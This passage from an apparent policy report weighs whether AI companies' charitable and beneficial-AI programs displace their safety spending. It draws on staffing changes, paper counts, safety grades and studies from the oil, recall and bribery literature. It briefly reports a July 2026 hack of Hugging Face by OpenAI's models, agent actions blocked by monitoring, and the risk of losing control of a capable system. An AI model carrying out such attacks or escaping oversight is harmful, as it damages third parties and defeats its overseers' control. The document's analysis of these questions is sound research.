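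What a company counts as giving can change the total even more. In March 2026, eight months after the Elevate pledge, Microsoft announced in *Empowering the nonprofit sector to meet tomorrow's challenges* (2026) that it would give nonprofits more than $5 billion in "discounts, donations, and grants" over the next year. That is more than the whole five-year pledge. But the new figure includes discounts and the Elevate pledge was for donations, so the difference doesn't mean Microsoft's annual giving rose sixfold. If Microsoft spreads the Elevate money evenly over five years and all of it counts toward the $5 billion, at least $4.2 billion must come from discounts and other giving.

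Microsoft's figure for poorer countries has the same problem. In *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, Smith and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Crampton, wrote that the company had invested more than $2 billion in its last fiscal year in technology and training programs in the Global South. Because that total includes grants, donated technology, training and "below-market product discounts", Microsoft can report spending in one region in one year that equals half of what it pledged worldwide over five years.

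Elevate combines donations with sales to schools and nonprofits, and Microsoft has promised to reinvest a share of the profits in nonprofit programs. A business that covers its own costs doesn't reduce the money available for safety and might add to the company's income. It is therefore a mistake to treat the $4 billion as money taken from safety or as the amount Microsoft sacrificed.

### Where Microsoft's charity and its testing overlap

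Some of Microsoft's work with poorer communities does help it find faults in AI systems. Many safety tests for other languages are translated from English and miss local expressions whose meaning changes in translation. Microsoft is helping partners in India, Japan, Korea and Singapore build a test set based on local language use, with 7,000 prompts of text and images in Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Japanese and Korean. Its researchers are also working with two organizations on Samiksha, a method in which communities in India help design the tests. Smith and Crampton say Samiksha finds failures that English-first tests routinely miss.

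This is the best evidence that the two kinds of work complement each other at Microsoft, but it is modest. The tests come mostly from researchers and an industry consortium, not from the grant programs. Microsoft also wants to sell AI in India, so it would have a commercial reason to test in Hindi even without its charitable programs.

The overlap also makes it harder to separate safety spending from spending on beneficial AI. Microsoft's 2024 responsible-AI report included $20 million worth of Azure credits for American academics, and its 2026 report included teacher training through Elevate. A safety total based on everything in those reports would include some beneficial-AI programs, with the Azure credits counted at list price.

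Smith announced Elevate and co-leads the executive council that oversees responsible AI, so his priorities could explain growth in both.

### Google's two kinds of beneficial program

Google does its beneficial work in two different parts of the company. Google.org, its charitable arm, gives grants and staff time to outside groups. Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, does its own scientific research, most famously with AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

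| Date | Beneficial-AI programs | Responsible-AI staffing |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google.org opens its AI Impact Challenge to nonprofits | Google adopts its AI principles |
| 2020 | | Timnit Gebru's departure, followed by others |
| 2021 | DeepMind opens a free database of AlphaFold's predictions | |
| January 2024 | | Press reports the breakup of Responsible Innovation |
| April 2024 | Google.org starts a fund for training in AI skills | |
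| August 2024 | | DeepMind reports growth in its safety team |

Google's first widely known loss of ethics staff came from a dispute over what researchers could publish, not over a budget. Platformer writes that the company fired the researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 after a paper critical of large language models, and that several more leaders of the department then left. Google described Gebru's departure as a resignation. No charitable program would have benefited from these departures.

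Google's Responsible Innovation team did work more like that of the team Microsoft closed. It reviewed Google's projects against the company's AI principles, which set out goals for the technology and some uses Google would not pursue. Wired reported in January 2024 that Google was splitting up the team after its leader left the role. Most members were to join the trust and safety department, which deals with abuse of Google's products. Google said the change would strengthen the work and spread it more widely, much as Microsoft had said of its own reorganization.

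The charitable program did grow about three months later, when Google.org announced its training fund. This is the closest match in timing at any of the three companies. But Google moved most of the reviewers to another department that works on harm, and there is no report that any of them, or the money for their salaries, went to Google.org. Layoffs could explain the change, since Bloomberg Law names Google among the companies whose trust and safety teams were affected by the 2023 cuts, and so could the race to release chatbots. Nobody has published a recording like Montgomery's for Google, so it is harder to choose between these explanations than it is for Microsoft.

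By contrast, leaders of DeepMind's artificial general intelligence safety team wrote on the Alignment Forum in August 2024 that the team had grown considerably in 2023 and was still growing. The team works on problems such as how to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors and how to tell when a model has acquired a dangerous ability, so a new hire there does not replace someone who reviewed a face-recognition product for fairness. Google could therefore truthfully say that it was expanding safety research in the same year that it broke up an ethics review team.

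DeepMind's scientific projects and safety work both need its researchers and chips, so they are more likely to compete than grants and safety work are in Google as a whole. DeepMind's safety team grew during the years when AlphaFold became a large public resource. This is evidence against strong displacement, though the team might have grown faster without the scientific projects. AlphaFold also has commercial value, since Alphabet, Google's parent, owns a drug-discovery company that builds on it, so DeepMind would probably have paid for much of this research without a charitable motive.

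### Meta's maps, model grants and closed teams

Meta, the owner of Facebook, closed two teams in fourteen months.

| Date | Beneficial-AI programs | Responsible-AI staffing |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Data for Good begins sharing maps with aid groups | |
| September 2022 | | Responsible Innovation team closed |
| July 2023 | Release of Llama 2, with a grant program for social uses | |
| November 2023 | | Responsible AI team broken up |
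| February 2025 | | Framework for catastrophic risks published |

Data for Good gives researchers and aid organizations maps of where people live and how they move after a disaster. Meta makes some of the maps by using AI to find buildings in satellite images. The later grants go to groups that use Llama, Meta's family of AI models, for purposes such as education and health. Anyone could already download Llama under Meta's license. Another download costs Meta almost nothing, and the user pays for the chips that run the model. Counting the models as an in-kind donation to each grantee would therefore make the program look far larger than its effect on Meta's budget, which comes mainly from the cash grants and the staff who choose the winners.

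Meta's Responsible Innovation team looked for ways the company's products could harm society, and consulted outside specialists while designers could still make changes. When The Wall Street Journal reported the team's closure in September 2022, Meta said that most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, but it did not guarantee them jobs. Meta was under strong pressure to save money. It cut 13% of its workforce that year, and by March 2023 it was planning further layoffs that could be as large, according to press reports that Platformer collected. The Llama grants did not exist when the team closed, so they could not have taken its budget. Data for Good was already five years old, and no report connects it to the closure.

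The Responsible AI team's work was more technical and included checking whether Meta's models treated different groups of people fairly. The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had moved most of the team to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the staff would continue to support responsible development. The breakup came a few months after the first Llama grant program, but the staff moved to product and infrastructure work, not to the grants. The breakup and the grants both make sense as parts of one product strategy. Meta wanted more engineers working on Llama and more people using it, and grants for charitable uses helped with the second aim.

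Meta did not replace the two teams it had closed with a single new one. Its February 2025 framework describes how it would assess models that might help someone carry out a catastrophic cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. In May 2025, citing internal documents, NPR reported that Meta planned to have AI approve most product changes that employees had reviewed for risks to privacy and society. If Meta carried out that plan, it kept a process for rare disasters while its employees spent less time reviewing everyday harms. The saving would have come from automation, and ending the Llama grants would not have restored the reviewers' role.

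## Outside counts of safety work across companies

Most AI companies do not disclose what they spend on safety, so outsiders estimate it from research papers, job titles, published policies and a few sets of financial accounts. These estimates cover several companies, so if they were good enough, they would show whether companies with large beneficial-AI programs do more or less safety work than others.

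### Papers

An early count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there. The largest group, 31 papers, was about improving how models learn from human feedback, and 19 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The authors did not count the companies' other papers, so we can't calculate from this count what share of all their papers was about safety. They also corrected their first version because a fault in their code had left out relevant papers.

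Counts of safety papers usually include work that also has a commercial purpose. Anthropic leaves such work out of its 6% figure. Training on human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful.

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 2,157 papers on generative AI that Meta, Microsoft and the same three companies published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 383 of them (18%) as safety and reliability research. The share falls to about 16% when each company is credited only for its own authors, compared with 12% at six American universities. The definition includes privacy, bias and ordinary reliability, so the share for severe risks must be much smaller. The data also lack the full version of OpenAI's best-known paper on human feedback, which has some 13,000 citations.

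Strauss and colleagues found that companies had largely left research on ethics and bias to universities. This is consistent with Microsoft, Google and Meta closing product ethics teams, though those teams mostly reviewed products and may never have published much.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) compared how the safety share of three companies' research changed over time. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and gave only the titles to a Gemini language model. The model estimated the probability that each title's subject was safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a title as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve to each company's share of safety titles. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic.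 Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023.

The decline at Anthropic may not be real. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts only on a separate site for alignment research, which Finke's program did not read. Finke also suggests Anthropic's product teams may have started publishing more. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so a few titles could change the direction of its curve. A blog post on a company's front page also represents a different amount of work from an entry in DeepMind's index.

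A more basic objection is that companies don't publish most of their research on improving leading models. Suppose a company finishes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects in a year, and publishes 8 safety papers and 12 capability papers. Safety is 10% of its projects but 40% of its papers. If the company does the same research the next year but publishes only 4 capability papers, safety's share of its papers rises to 67%. Something like this may be happening. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back from competitors.

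Companies also withhold some safety research, which Delaney and colleagues point out can help competitors or people trying to get around safeguards. This lowers safety's share of published papers, but withholding capability research probably raises it more, since rivals would usually gain more from that research. So safety's share of published work probably overstates its share of all work on leading models.

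DeepMind's scientific projects distort the comparison in the opposite direction. DeepMind can publish work on proteins without helping rivals improve their chatbots, and every such paper lowers the share of its papers that are about safety. A paper count could make a beneficial-AI program appear to displace safety research even if the program took no staff or compute from that research.

Papers also appear long after the work begins. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a count of research papers relevant to extreme risks. OpenAI's total rose from 2 in 2023 to 12 in 2024, the year it closed the Superalignment team. Some of the 12 presumably reported work the team had done before it closed. Anyone judging the closure by that year's count would have concluded that safety research was thriving.

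### Staff

Olson (2026) wrote in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, and called the staffing figures behind this a "rough estimate". Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column on a news curation site, reports that Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The summary adds that the counting method is undisclosed, so the figure deserves little weight.

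The result could easily double depending on which jobs count as safety work. Alignment researchers, people who attack models to find faults, abuse moderators and policy staff could all arguably be included. For example, if Olson left out 300 people who deal with abuse of the companies' products (a hypothetical number), including them would raise the share to about 6%. The average also hides large differences between companies. Mentat gives two or three safety staff at xAI and about 200 at OpenAI. If Olson's total includes both figures, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have about 170 between them.

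Companies could replace such estimates with real numbers, but most have chosen not to. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked nine AI companies roughly how many full-time technical staff their safety research teams had. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported "10+" for a team working on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but did not give their sizes.

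OpenAI's safety staff have since become harder to count. Its survey answer named Johannes Heidecke as the leader of one of its two main safety groups. That July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI was merging safety with research under a new vice president. The merger could bring more researchers into safety work part-time, or it could move safety specialists onto other projects. A count of full-time safety jobs would miss the added part-time work and might be slow to show that specialists had moved.

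### Grades

For the index, seven outside experts graded the nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. The next three were OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32), and the other five scored below 1.

None of the indicators measures how much a company spends on its own safety work or how many people do it. The closest ones cover published safety research and support for outside researchers. That support includes some funding, such as a Google DeepMind fund that gives outside safety researchers $5 million to $15 million a year. The institute says companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

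A company can also improve on several indicators while spending almost nothing, for example by publishing its whistleblowing policy or endorsing a statement on superintelligence, and a company that doubled its safety budget could still lose marks for withdrawing a promise. The reviewers criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their commitments to pause, which would not have required any of them to cut a safety team.

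Low grades may partly reflect a failure to answer the institute's survey. Five companies answered it, and the four that did not (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the last four places. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the grading penalizes companies that release their models openly, because their customers can add their own safety controls.

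In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded only the written policies of 12 companies. Scores on the 65 criteria ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. The Future of Life Institute's grading also put Anthropic first, but the two gradings are not independent, because the institute's section on these policies used indicators from SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling, Murray and colleagues work.

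One survey answer did mention a beneficial-AI program. When the institute asked whether companies had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence controllable, safe and beneficial, OpenAI described its safety research, then cited the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge for health and AI resilience. The resilience funding is relevant to the question, but curing diseases does not help keep an AI system under control. The answer does not seem to have swayed the reviewers, who gave OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, the area that covers such plans. Dario Amodei later responded similarly to criticism about safety by listing Anthropic's gift of shares.

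### Accounts

Financial accounts record spending directly, but only a few AI companies have published detailed ones. Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai.

| | Anthropic, full year | Minimax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
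| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | | 27% | 15% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies come from documents they published when they listed their shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's projections, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

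Safety spending has no row of its own because it is spread across the others. Alignment experiments use research compute, misuse filters run alongside the models that serve customers, and safety researchers' salaries come under staff. If Anthropic's 6% share from one week in July 2026 had applied throughout 2025, safety research would have used about $250 million of the company's $4.1 billion in research compute, or 2.5% of all its expenses. This estimate covers only compute. No similar estimate is possible for Minimax or Z.ai because no safety share is available for either.

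More detailed accounts would not necessarily help separate safety spending from other spending. Gan calculates from Anthropic's 2026 filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% to 38% of its compute spending. The remainder includes safety research, capability research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Gan also notes that a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. An auditor with every invoice would still need to find out what each experiment was for.

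### Whether larger programs go with more safety work

The table combines the Future of Life Institute's figures with the companies' main beneficial-AI programs.

| Company | Safety papers, January 2023 to May 2026 | Index score | Main beneficial-AI programs |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 | 5% of its shares, announced October 2026 |
| OpenAI | 28 | 2.28 | Foundation grants: $1 billion approved in 2026, including AI resilience |
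| Google | 40 (DeepMind) | 2.01 (DeepMind) | Google.org grants and DeepMind's scientific projects |
| Meta | 9 | 1.32 | Data for Good and grants for uses of Llama |
| Microsoft | Not counted | Not graded | Over $4 billion in cash and technology over five years |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have substantial beneficial-AI programs, and they lead on both papers and grades. If such programs displaced a great deal of safety work, one might expect these companies to do worse than the others. This is only weak evidence against strong displacement, because the three are also among the richest AI developers. Anthropic spent about 15 times as much in a year as Z.ai would have at its early-2025 rate. A company that large can afford more charity and more safety research than Z.ai, even if each dollar of charity takes something from safety.

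Most of the programs also came too late to have affected the papers. All 46 of Anthropic's papers came out before it announced its gift of shares. OpenAI published 23 of its 28 before 2026, when the Foundation began making grants on a large scale. Google's and Meta's programs are older, so this objection applies less to them.

The companies rank differently depending on the measure. OpenAI is ahead of Google DeepMind on grades but well behind it on papers. The beneficial-AI programs are even harder to rank, because the companies report them in different units. Microsoft has the largest multi-year pledge in the table with a stated dollar value, but the index doesn't include the company. Adding Microsoft could strengthen the apparent link or remove it.

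Some of the link may also come from how the index is scored. One of its governance indicators counts lasting commitments to social welfare and benefit sharing as well as to safety, so a company that wrote charitable aims into its legal structure could earn a better safety grade without doing more safety work.

Even perfect data on the four graded companies in the table would not be enough to show whether beneficial-AI programs complement or displace safety spending. Suppose someone could reliably rank the companies by program size and by safety spending. Four companies can be ordered in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match exactly 1 time in 24, and would either match or be exact opposites 1 time in 12. These odds also assume that each company decides independently, which is unlikely because the companies copy one another and respond to the same laws.

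## Corporate giving and safety in other industries

Four AI companies are too few to show whether more generous companies are also more cautious, but other industries have records on thousands of companies. Governments and newspapers have counted oil spills, product recalls and bribery cases for decades, so researchers can check whether companies that do more good works later do more harm or less. Most of these researchers measure harm rather than spending on prevention, so their results are only indirect evidence about displacement.

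### Oil companies that give more and spill more

Luo and colleagues could compare American oil companies' giving with their spills because companies must report spills, their foundations must report donations to the tax authorities, and both records are public. According to the Carlson School of Management's *Carlson Faculty Show The Dark Side of Corporate Philanthropy Reputation Insurance*, each $100,000 in donations was associated with additional spills the next year that caused between $160,000 and $1.9 million in damage. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

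A company might give more because it expects an accident. Suppose a $1 million donation would reduce a company's losses after a spill by $20 million (both figures are invented). If the company has a 10% chance of a spill that year, the donation saves it $2 million on average, which is more than it cost. If the chance is 1%, the donation saves only $200,000. This is why the dirty firms had more reason to give when Luo and colleagues modelled a market with "clean and dirty firms". Economists call this adverse selection. Another possibility is that a good reputation makes a company careless, which they call moral hazard.

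Only moral hazard would count as displacement. If adverse selection explains the whole link, stopping the donations would not prevent a single spill.

To test the insurance idea, Luo and colleagues examined which kinds of spills were linked to giving. The link was stronger for spills that companies could have prevented, and in states where citizens were less able to hold companies to account. (In their summary for managers, they go further and say the link appeared only in those cases.) This makes some innocent explanations less likely. For instance, a company that has more wells and pipelines should also have more spills that it could not have prevented. But the test can't separate adverse selection from moral hazard, because both predict more preventable spills. Luo and colleagues conclude only that the results fit a mixture of the two.

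Location could also explain part of the link. Oil companies often have to work near ecologically vulnerable areas because of geology (Frynas 2012). A company with difficult sites would probably have more spills and more reason to win over worried neighbours with donations. Wealth is a less likely explanation, because energy companies tend to have slightly fewer spills after years of strong cash flow.

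*Using philanthropy as insurance*, in which the Philanthropy Chair at ESSEC, a French business school, summarizes the study, warns that the study does not prove causation and that the oil industry is too unusual to represent other industries. It also reports that generous companies were less likely to face lawsuits, and that donations gave the most protection after accidents caused by negligence. If so, donations protect companies most where punishment would do the most to encourage care.

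### Charity, product safety and recalls

Minor (2015), in *The Value of Corporate Citizenship*, separated charity from safety more clearly than the oil study did. He compared product recalls from 1991 to 2012 by large American companies in the S&P 500 with two ratings by KLD, a company that grades businesses for investors. The community rating covers charity, volunteering and support for local housing and schools. The product rating includes quality checks and honest marketing.

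Companies with the best community ratings were more likely to have a recall the next year, and companies with the best product ratings were less likely to have one. Both results held after Minor adjusted for companies' finances, industry and year. Recalls were no more common among companies with middling community ratings than among those with the worst, so only the most charitable group, about 13% of the sample, had the extra risk.

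The two results fit the idea that charity makes managers careless, but there are other explanations. Companies that never had a recall made up 93.5% of Minor's observations, which left too few to compare each company with itself before and after it became charitable. He had to compare different companies instead, and a carmaker with a famous brand may both donate more and recall more than a firm that sells software to banks. A conscientious company may also recall a doubtful product sooner, so more recalls need not mean more accidents. The product result is less surprising, because KLD lowers that rating for safety violations.

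Minor's share-price results are also evidence against the carelessness explanation. In the two days around a recall, companies with the best product ratings lost about 3% less of their value than those with the worst, a difference worth roughly $1 billion to the average company with a recall. The best community ratings gave no protection. If managers knew this, they had no reason to rely on their charitable reputation and become less careful. Minor suggests that some companies' charity was insincere and that investors punished them when a recall brought scrutiny, but he added this explanation to the theory to account for the result.

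### Good works that follow harm

A company may also take up good works because it has already done harm. Kotchen and Moon (2011), in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, tested this with KLD's ratings of 2,914 American companies from 1991 to 2005. They counted each company's faults, such as tax disputes and toxic emissions, in one year and its good works in the next. When a company's faults rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies differ), its good works rose by about a tenth of a standard deviation the following year. The effect is small but statistically significant, and it comes from comparing each company with itself over time.

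This finding makes the oil study harder to interpret. If spills prompt donations, and companies that spill once tend to spill again, donations will come before the next spill without causing it. But Kotchen and Moon offer no direct support for this among oil refiners, because they found no clear effect in the group of 45 companies that includes refining, rubber and plastics. An average-sized effect could easily go undetected in so small a group. The effect was clearer in industries such as banking and cars.

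Some of the good works were probably attempts to fix a company's own faults. Within a single category, the link between faults and good works was strongest for the environment, where good works include preventing pollution and recycling. A company that caused pollution and then worked to prevent it was spending more on safety, which is the opposite of displacement. The results for corporate governance fit the cynical reading better, because companies that KLD criticized for faults such as excessive executive pay did more good works in most other categories but no more in governance. Faults in product safety led to no clear increase in either community works or product quality.

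The 2011 paper called the relationship causal, but Kotchen and Moon's 2012 abstract says only "relationship". The weaker word seems right, because a new chief executive, for example, could be responsible for both a run of scandals one year and a charitable foundation the next. The ratings are also crude, as Kotchen and Moon partly concede. They cite earlier work showing that KLD's ratings of environmental faults summarize a company's past record well, but that its ratings of environmental strengths do not predict future performance.

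### Moral licensing by executives and workers

Ormiston and Wong looked for moral licensing among the leaders of large companies. According to Nealon (2013), they started with the 2002 Fortune 500 list and kept the 49 companies whose chief executives had received substantial press coverage. Companies that had behaved more responsibly were more likely to behave irresponsibly later, with roughly one bad action for every five good ones. The tendency was stronger when the chief executive tried to project a moral image.

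This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only 49 companies, all chosen for press coverage. Reporters who follow a chief executive closely will find more of both the good and the bad, and when something goes wrong, it makes a better story if the executive has posed as moral. The good actions also included flexible working hours, which are not charity. Nobody measured whether the executives felt entitled to misbehave, so "license" is an interpretation of the pattern.

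List and Momeni, in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, avoided many of these problems by running an experiment. They hired more than 3,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to transcribe images. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* explains that they paid part of the wage in advance, so workers could easily cheat by taking the money and doing nothing, or by falsely reporting that an image was unreadable. Workers who read that the employer would donate to UNICEF's education programs were 20% more likely to cheat, or 30% more likely if the message said the donation was made on their behalf. The published version of *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports more than 1,500 workers and a 24% increase.

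In a second experiment, List and Momeni moved part of workers' wages into donations. Cheating rose by 25% when they moved 5% of the wage and by 53% when they moved 29%. Those workers earned less, though, so resentment may explain some of the increase.

Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, got the opposite result on the same website. They hired people to make market research calls and leave five voicemails. The workers didn't know that the researchers owned the phone numbers and could check which calls were real. Workers who had read about the employer's good works falsely reported 0.65 fewer calls on average, and those who had signed an honour pledge falsely reported 0.54 fewer. Neither the reading nor the pledge made workers less likely to claim bonuses they had not earned.

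Wording may explain why the two experiments disagree. Burbano and Chiles note that List and Momeni's main results were statistically significant only when the message said that the donation was "on behalf of all workers". Few companies talk about their charity that way. In Burbano and Chiles's survey of about 200 full-time employees, an employer's good works made people feel worse about lying to the employer and did not make them feel that they personally were doing good. But in their field experiment, workers who said they volunteered for charities lied more, which fits moral licensing. The most likely reading is that people may feel licensed by their own good deeds, and much less by their employer's. Neither experiment involved safety, and skipping a transcription is very different from skipping a safety inspection.

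### Smaller penalties for bribery

Reputation works as insurance only if people punish well-regarded companies less. *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 131 cases from 1989 to 2016 under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. Prosecutors settle almost all such cases by bargaining, starting from the revenue the bribes brought in, which let the researchers compare penalties for bribes of similar value. A KLD social responsibility rating one point higher, on a scale adjusted for industry and year, went with a penalty about 30% lower.

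Well-rated companies might receive smaller penalties because their bribes are less outrageous. To address this, Hong and colleagues used the length of the legal code in each company's home state, relative to the state's population. States with longer codes by this measure tend to have better-rated companies, but state law has little to do with what a foreign subsidiary pays an official abroad. This method put the reduction in penalties at 65%, or $14.3 million off an average of $22 million.

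The 65% figure is an overstatement. Hong and colleagues read it directly from a calculation in logarithms, which is accurate only for small effects. The exact conversion gives 48%, and it lowers the 30% figure to 26%. The two figures also come from different formulas. With the formula behind the 30% figure, the legal-code method gives a reduction of 36%. An earlier version, *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015), estimated the saving at only $2 million. Well-rated companies pay less in every version, but the estimated size of the reduction varies.

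Charity is also only one of about 60 things in the rating, and a company could earn the same point with a well-funded pension plan. Even a saving of $14.3 million is less than 0.06% of the $25.6 billion that the average company in the sample was worth, and would hardly persuade executives to stop training staff against bribery. A discount on the largest penalties, which run to billions of dollars, could matter more. Displacement would require well-rated companies to spend less on prevention, which the researchers did not measure.

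### Where good works and good conduct go together

Several studies find that companies that do more good works also behave better in other ways. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2011) compared eBay listings that included a charitable donation with otherwise matching listings from the same seller that didn't. Buyers responded well to the donations, mainly when the seller had little history on the site. Sellers who gave more also drew fewer customer complaints, so buyers who took charity as a sign of honesty were right on average. Because the complaints finding compares different sellers, it doesn't show that giving made anyone more honest.

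More honest eBay sellers donated more, but so did oil companies that spilled more oil. The difference may be due to how soon customers discover a fault. An eBay buyer knows within days whether the goods are bad and can warn others, so a dishonest seller gets little lasting benefit from a donation. An oil company can neglect a pipeline for years before anyone outside notices, while its donations keep earning goodwill.

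Studies of workplace injuries also tend to suggest that giving and safety rise together. Among listed Korean companies from 2012 to 2014, those with higher ratings for environmental, social and governance practices lost fewer working days to injuries. But these ratings cover much more than charity and may partly reflect how a company treats its staff. Haga, Huhtamäki and colleagues found that American companies with a stronger corporate culture, as measured by a machine-learning method, had fewer workplace violations and paid lower fines. These companies also spent more on safety, which most of the other studies don't measure. Culture could plausibly increase both giving and safety, so these results don't show that one increases the other.

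The bribery cases suggest the same conclusion. The companies involved had an average KLD rating of about −1, compared with 0.1 for all rated companies, so well-rated companies may bribe less often. Hong and colleagues note that prosecutors may also have been more reluctant to charge well-rated companies.

These studies are about as strong as the ones that find harm, so reading only one group would be misleading. Nearly all the studies in both groups compare companies that differ in many other ways. The experiments avoid that problem, but they tested small tasks and reached opposite conclusions.

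### BP and the Texas City explosion

Two inquiries examined why BP's safety failed in the 2000s while its green image was at its height. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through an outdated vent system and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

| Date | Green programs | Refinery safety |
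|---|---|---|
| 1999 | | BP tells its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% |
| 2000 | New sunburst logo and the slogan "Beyond Petroleum" | |
| 2002 | | Engineers propose a safer vent system, and BP chooses a cheaper option |
| Late 2004 | | BP asks refineries for another 25% cut |
| March 2005 | | Texas City explosion |
| November 2005 | BP Alternative Energy: up to $8 billion over ten years | |
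| January 2007 | | Baker panel reports |

BP set up the panel, led by former secretary of state James Baker, on the advice of the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents. The panel examined process safety, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions, at all five of BP's American refineries. It found that BP had concentrated on personal safety, such as preventing falls and vehicle accidents, and had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that its refineries were safe. It also found that BP had not always provided the resources that process safety needed, but it lacked the evidence to say whether the company had deliberately withheld money to cut costs.

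The Chemical Safety Board's report two months later went further, concluding that cost-cutting, a failure to invest and pressure to keep up production had damaged safety at Texas City. The dates support this, since the first cuts came soon after BP merged with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, and before the new logo. BP launched its large alternative-energy business eight months after the explosion, so the money for it could not have come from the refinery's earlier budgets. BP had run a smaller solar business for years, but neither inquiry blamed it for the refinery's lack of money.

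BP could also have paid for both. The $8 billion came to at most $800 million a year, less than 4% of the company's 2005 profit of about $22 billion, so the refinery budgets were its managers' choice. Investor pressure can push managers towards such choices in any industry. EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the ‘Cost of Doing Business’ at Some Companies?* describes research by Caskey and Ozel, who found higher injury rates at companies that only just met analysts' profit forecasts. Those companies appeared to increase workloads and spend less on training or maintenance.

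Reputation is harder to rule out than money. BP's green image may have made investors and journalists less likely to look closely at its refineries, although the inquiries did not test that. In 2008 BP's new chief executive, Tony Hayward, said its safety record was among the best in the industry, Nealon writes. Two years later the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people and caused the worst offshore oil spill in American history. A study of the spill by Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, cited by Hong and colleagues, found that advertising could counter customers' bad opinion of the company. This is some evidence that BP's image helped it after the spill, but it doesn't show that BP took less care beforehand because it expected to be forgiven.

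### What carries over to AI companies

The reasoning about adverse selection applies to AI companies with little change. A company that expects its models to cause trouble has more to gain from a good reputation, so finding that a generous company has a poor safety record would not prove that its generosity caused the record. In the oil study, giving was most strongly associated with preventable spills where outsiders had the least power to check. This result may also apply to AI companies, since outsiders can rarely see how they test their models or divide their compute.

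The experiments on workers are a weaker guide, because safety researchers at an AI company have chosen careers in preventing harm and have colleagues who would notice if they stopped working. If licensing does occur, personal gifts are more likely to cause it than corporate programs are, so Anthropic's matching of its employees' donations is a better place to look for it than its discounts for charities. Even for personal giving, the evidence consists mainly of what some temporary workers said about their volunteering.

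The lesson from BP's mistake about injury rates transfers more easily to AI companies, which also have plenty of data on small, frequent problems, such as the agent actions that Anthropic's monitoring blocks. Those figures could really improve and still provide little evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, just as fewer falls at a refinery provided little evidence about the risk of an explosion.

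The statistical methods are the hardest to apply to AI because they need many events. Minor's companies had a recall in about 0.9% of company-years. If, for illustration, serious AI accidents happened at that rate, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Meta would together have about one every 22 years. That is too few to show whether charitable programs made accidents more likely. Some AI risks, such as losing control of a very capable system, may also be too severe to wait for a second case.

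Researchers could count smaller incidents instead, such as the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. But oil companies must legally report spills, and spills are usually visible, while an AI company may be the only one that knows its model misbehaved in a test. A company that spends more on monitoring will also find more incidents, so a simple count could make the company with the largest safety budget look the most dangerous.

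## Beneficial-AI programs in policy debates

American prosecutors showed leniency to well-regarded companies in bribery cases after the misconduct had already occurred. Good works could affect safety more if they changed what policymakers heard while writing the rules, because a weaker law could lower safety spending at every company it covers.

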